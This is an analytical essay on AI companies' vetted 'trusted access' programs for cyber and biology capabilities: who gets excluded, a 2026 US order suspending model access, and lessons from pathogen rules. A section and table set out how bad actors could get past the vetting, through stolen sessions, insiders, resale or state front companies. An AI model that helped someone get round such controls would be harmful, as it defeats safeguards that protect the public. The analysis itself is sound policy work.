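Independent researchers who write exploits can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, because only organizations may apply. OpenAI also generally reserves its more permissive tier for organizations. A researcher could register a company, but a new firm wouldn't meet the one-year rule for small testing firms. A recent CVE credit would exempt the firm from that rule, but the credit must be in the firm's own name, so flaws the founders reported while working elsewhere apparently wouldn't count.

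Joining can also carry a financial risk that a bank can accept more easily than a company with three employees. OpenAI requires organizations to reimburse it for damages owed to third parties if anyone uses their approved accounts in violation of its terms, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. The wording seems to include misuse by someone who steals an account.

Small laboratories have even fewer options, because OpenAI's biology program accepts only selected institutions that already have a service agreement. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, the virologist in Taiwan writes that the university has no institutional account and no budget for one, so researchers pay for their own subscriptions. The thread's first post warns of a new barrier for scientists in Brazil and other countries, who already have less access to computing,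 specialized software and laboratory supplies.

An American doctoral student in the same thread proposes that OpenAI verify individual scientists every year, using background checks, transcripts, grant applications and published papers. The student concedes that background checks would be easier for US citizens than for colleagues abroad.

A defender's location can count against her in cybersecurity too. In October, Anthropic said it might reject an organization for reasons including the laws where it operates and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to another use or force the organization to give up its access. Anthropic named no countries, so an honest firm can't tell in advance whether its location will count against it.

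Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This could exclude a company that does only defensive work, such as protecting a defense ministry's email. Governments' own testing teams can apply for Red Team Access. OpenAI has a separate government tier, which contractors may use only for approved government work.

Some organizations can't let an AI company keep their data, perhaps because they handle medical records or evidence from a client's break-in. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form for the program, excluded organizations with zero data retention. Anthropic now admits those that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, other users of Mythos models must accept 30 days of retention by default. OpenAI doesn't automatically grant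 zero retention to members of its program either. In *Zero Data Retention request path is too unclear and frustrating*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that small European companies can't find out whether they qualify for zero retention.

The companies' program pages don't give actual waiting times or the number of applications and rejections, so it is hard to say how many defenders these rules exclude. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer every applicant within seven business days. By December, its target for Defense Access was two days. Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider then wait about five more business days for Mythos. A hospital that uses Claude this way and applied during a ransomware attack could therefore wait a week even if Anthropic met its two-day target.

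### How attackers could get in

OpenAI acknowledges that its checks won't prevent all misuse. Someone could steal an approved account, abuse one from inside an organization, resell access, or get approval for a real company that secretly works for a hostile government.

| Route | Main controls | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Phishing-resistant login, short-lived keys, managed devices | An intruder already on an approved user's computer |
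| Dishonest insider | Background checks, seat limits, monitoring | Harmful work that looks like the insider's normal job |
| Resale through a product | Separate approval for client work, bans on resale | A reseller who hides its customers, or a customer who misuses the results |
| State group behind a real company | Business checks, evidence of past work, government review of the highest tier | A company that mostly does genuine work |

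Phishing-resistant login usually relies on a security key or a particular device, so a fake login page can't collect a password that an attacker could reuse. But it doesn't protect the session after login, so a thief who copies valid login tokens, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate did, may not need to log in.

Managed devices, which an organization configures and monitors centrally, make this kind of theft harder. But Anthropic requires them only for Specialized Access. Defense Access doesn't require the organization to control the devices, although it includes Mythos models. Anthropic's console enforces the rules on keys, but for other rules, such as background checks, the company relies on the organization's assurance that it complies.

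Seat limits reduce the number of people who could misuse an organization's access. Suppose 1 in 1,000 approved users is dishonest. A team of 75 then has about a 7% chance of including at least one, and a team of 25 about 2.5%. But the limit applies to each organization, not the whole program, so if Anthropic approved 1,000 teams of 75, the program would include about 75 dishonest users.

In the two higher tiers, organizations may add only members of the team named in their application. Monitoring might expose an insider who attacks an unrelated target, but it would be less likely to catch a tester who finds a flaw in software her employer is supposed to test and then sells it to a criminal. OpenAI requires customers to report suspected misuse immediately, which depends on the customer noticing it.

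Resellers can be persistent. The operator of the banned platform for life scientists returned within days. A verified company would have more to lose, because it applied under its own name.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that security products can reach more people at lower risk if customers get a specific result, such as a patch, and can't prompt the model. A customer then can't simply ask for an exploit. But a list of unfixed flaws would also help an attacker, and a scanner meant only for customers' own code needs a way to verify ownership.

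A state group is the hardest to keep out. GTG-1002's operators only pretended to work for a security firm, but a patient group could set up a real one, hire two certified testers and do honest work for a year. Anthropic could then verify every document without learning who controls the firm. An honest firm can also become a risk if its government orders it to hand over its account. Anthropic tries to reduce that risk by considering a firm's legal environment before approving it, but this makes it harder for honest firms in some countries to qualify.

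### Who decides who is a defender

OpenAI's terms give it even more freedom to withdraw access than Anthropic's do. It can suspend a customer without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. Companies often turn away customers, but a security team that loses the strongest model may not find an equally good replacement.

The AI companies also sell security products that compete with those of some applicants. In August, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, its own product for scanning code. Selected partners were also building Mythos into their tools, but in October other companies could only express interest in offering products based on the program's models. By December, Anthropic was accepting applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model, but still not for products whose customers can prompt it. Anthropic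 was deciding when potential competitors could use a model that its own product already used, though the delay may have been entirely for safety reasons.

Early partners have an advantage too. Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing and is moving them into Specialized Access without a new review for current models. New applicants have to pass the joint review with the US government.

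The US government's role could be awkward for other countries. A foreign national grid operator that wanted Claude's help to test its own power network would still need to pass the joint review, even with full permission from its regulator. The US government may have good information about front companies, but it also has its own interests, and the operator might not want to tell a foreign government which parts of its grid it considers weak. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organizations in the US and abroad.

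### The June 2026 cutoff

Verified users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Only a small number of Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received an order by letter from the US Commerce Department under national security export controls. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable or Mythos. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

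The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic understood that the government was reacting to the bypass that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. A cybersecurity chief executive who saw the research said it wasn't geared toward offense, according to Ma (2026).

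Mythos partners also lost access, though the bypass gave them little or nothing new. They already had permission to do much of the work that Fable's filters block. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes widespread frustration. The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that leaders from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom signed the open letter against the restrictions.

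On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, reportedly about 100 of them (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). But Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

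The first defenders to regain access to Mythos had been without it for two weeks. A team looking for old flaws in its code may have lost little, since Anthropic expected other companies to take much longer, 6 to 12 months, to catch up. But two weeks is a very long time for someone responding to a break-in, though Anthropic's older models remained available throughout.

Critics disagreed about the government's motives. Kahn reports that some saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was just extremely hawkish about security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent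 process set out in law.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Trusted access can therefore be imposed by a government as well as offered by a company.

In response to the order, law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, a company could cut off only foreigners the next time, which could spare American defenders. The controls would also make it easier for the government to keep a ban in place, because fewer Americans would be affected and complain.

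### The case for vetting anyway

OpenAI has responded to concerns about exclusion by saying that better verification and more automated checks will widen access, SecurityBrief reports. Automated checks can let a company process thousands of applicants, and a published standard may be fairer than a list of favored partners. But an automated system also needs a way to correct its mistakes.

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing OpenAI's identity check and still being told that the account was ineligible. OpenAI's staff replied that they couldn't explain or override the result and that the program didn't allow retries or appeals. They later agreed to keep investigating through a support ticket. A teammate had been approved after trying several devices, and Anthropic had approved the researcher instantly. This is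 one person's account, but letting a human reviewer correct such cases would take little work and wouldn't require OpenAI to lower its standards.

A stronger reply is that most defenders don't need the highest tiers, since Defense Access already covers incident response and malware analysis. Some excluded groups can also benefit through products they don't directly control. For example, Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits to organizations that help secure open-source software. Some companies that specialize in attacks can also join the program. Escape, which sells automated offensive security testing, says Anthropic admitted it for research.

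This reply is much weaker in biology, where Anthropic and OpenAI have announced no comparable lower tier that an independent scientist can join. It also doesn't help a penetration tester whose main work is developing exploits.

Without vetting, the strongest models may not be released at all, or may go only to a few dozen companies, as Mythos Preview did in April. Trusted access has since let in many more people than that. The case for vetting is weaker for abilities that open-weight models already have, because people who are excluded will mostly use another tool.

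### The US rules on dangerous pathogens

The United States has restricted access to dangerous organisms and toxins for decades. Congress tightened the rules after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. Laboratories that possess listed agents, such as the anthrax bacterium or Ebola virus, must register with the government, and scientists must pass an FBI security risk assessment before working with these agents.

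The anthrax letters also show why vetting can't eliminate the risk from insiders. The FBI concluded that they were sent by Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory. He died before a trial, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had legitimate access to anthrax because he worked on defenses against it.

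In a 2010 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues examined how the new laws had affected research on anthrax and Ebola. They found that the number of papers and authors grew after 2002, and that research didn't become concentrated in a few institutions. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in US research funding as before.

Vetting may not have caused the whole increase, because funding rose sharply after the attacks and some of it may have gone to new buildings or to projects that hadn't yet produced papers. The rules may still have harmed research even though the number of papers grew, since the extra money could have hidden the harm. Most researchers who apply to an AI company's program get no new funding to cover the paperwork and security controls.

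The pathogen rules give applicants some protections that the AI programs lack. The government publishes the list of restricted agents, and the law defines who is barred, including people with serious criminal convictions and most visitors from countries that the US considers sponsors of terrorism. These rules can still be unfair to an individual, but a scientist who is denied access can find out which rule applies to her and ask for a review to challenge a mistake.

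Controlling a physical sample is also easier than controlling a model's answers. An inspector can find a missing sample by checking a laboratory's freezer against its inventory, but a user can copy an exploit without anything going missing. AI companies therefore have to rely more on monitoring, which makes it difficult to accommodate organizations that can't share their data.

### Measuring whether a program works

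An AI company that wants to show whom it excludes would have to publish the number of applications, approvals and rejections for each tier, broken down by country and size of organization. It should also report how long the slowest tenth of applications took, since an average can hide a few very long delays. Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of rejected applications and estimate how many the company should have approved.

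Leakage is harder to measure because successful attackers try not to be noticed. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 randomly chosen approved accounts and finds no misuse. If its monitoring catches every case, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of accounts are misused. If monitoring catches only half of the cases, the limit rises to about 0.6%, or 6 accounts in 1,000, and even one misused account could be too many with Specialized Access.

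A company could also hire testers to apply under false identities, steal accounts set up for the test or try to resell access. These tests would show how often each control fails and how long the company takes to react. They would be more informative than a count of banned accounts because the testers would know how many attempts they had made.

Finally, Anthropic needs to know whether approval helps defenders do more. Because it has a backlog of Red Team applications, it could admit equally qualified teams in random order, then compare how many flaws the early and late groups fix while the late group is still waiting.
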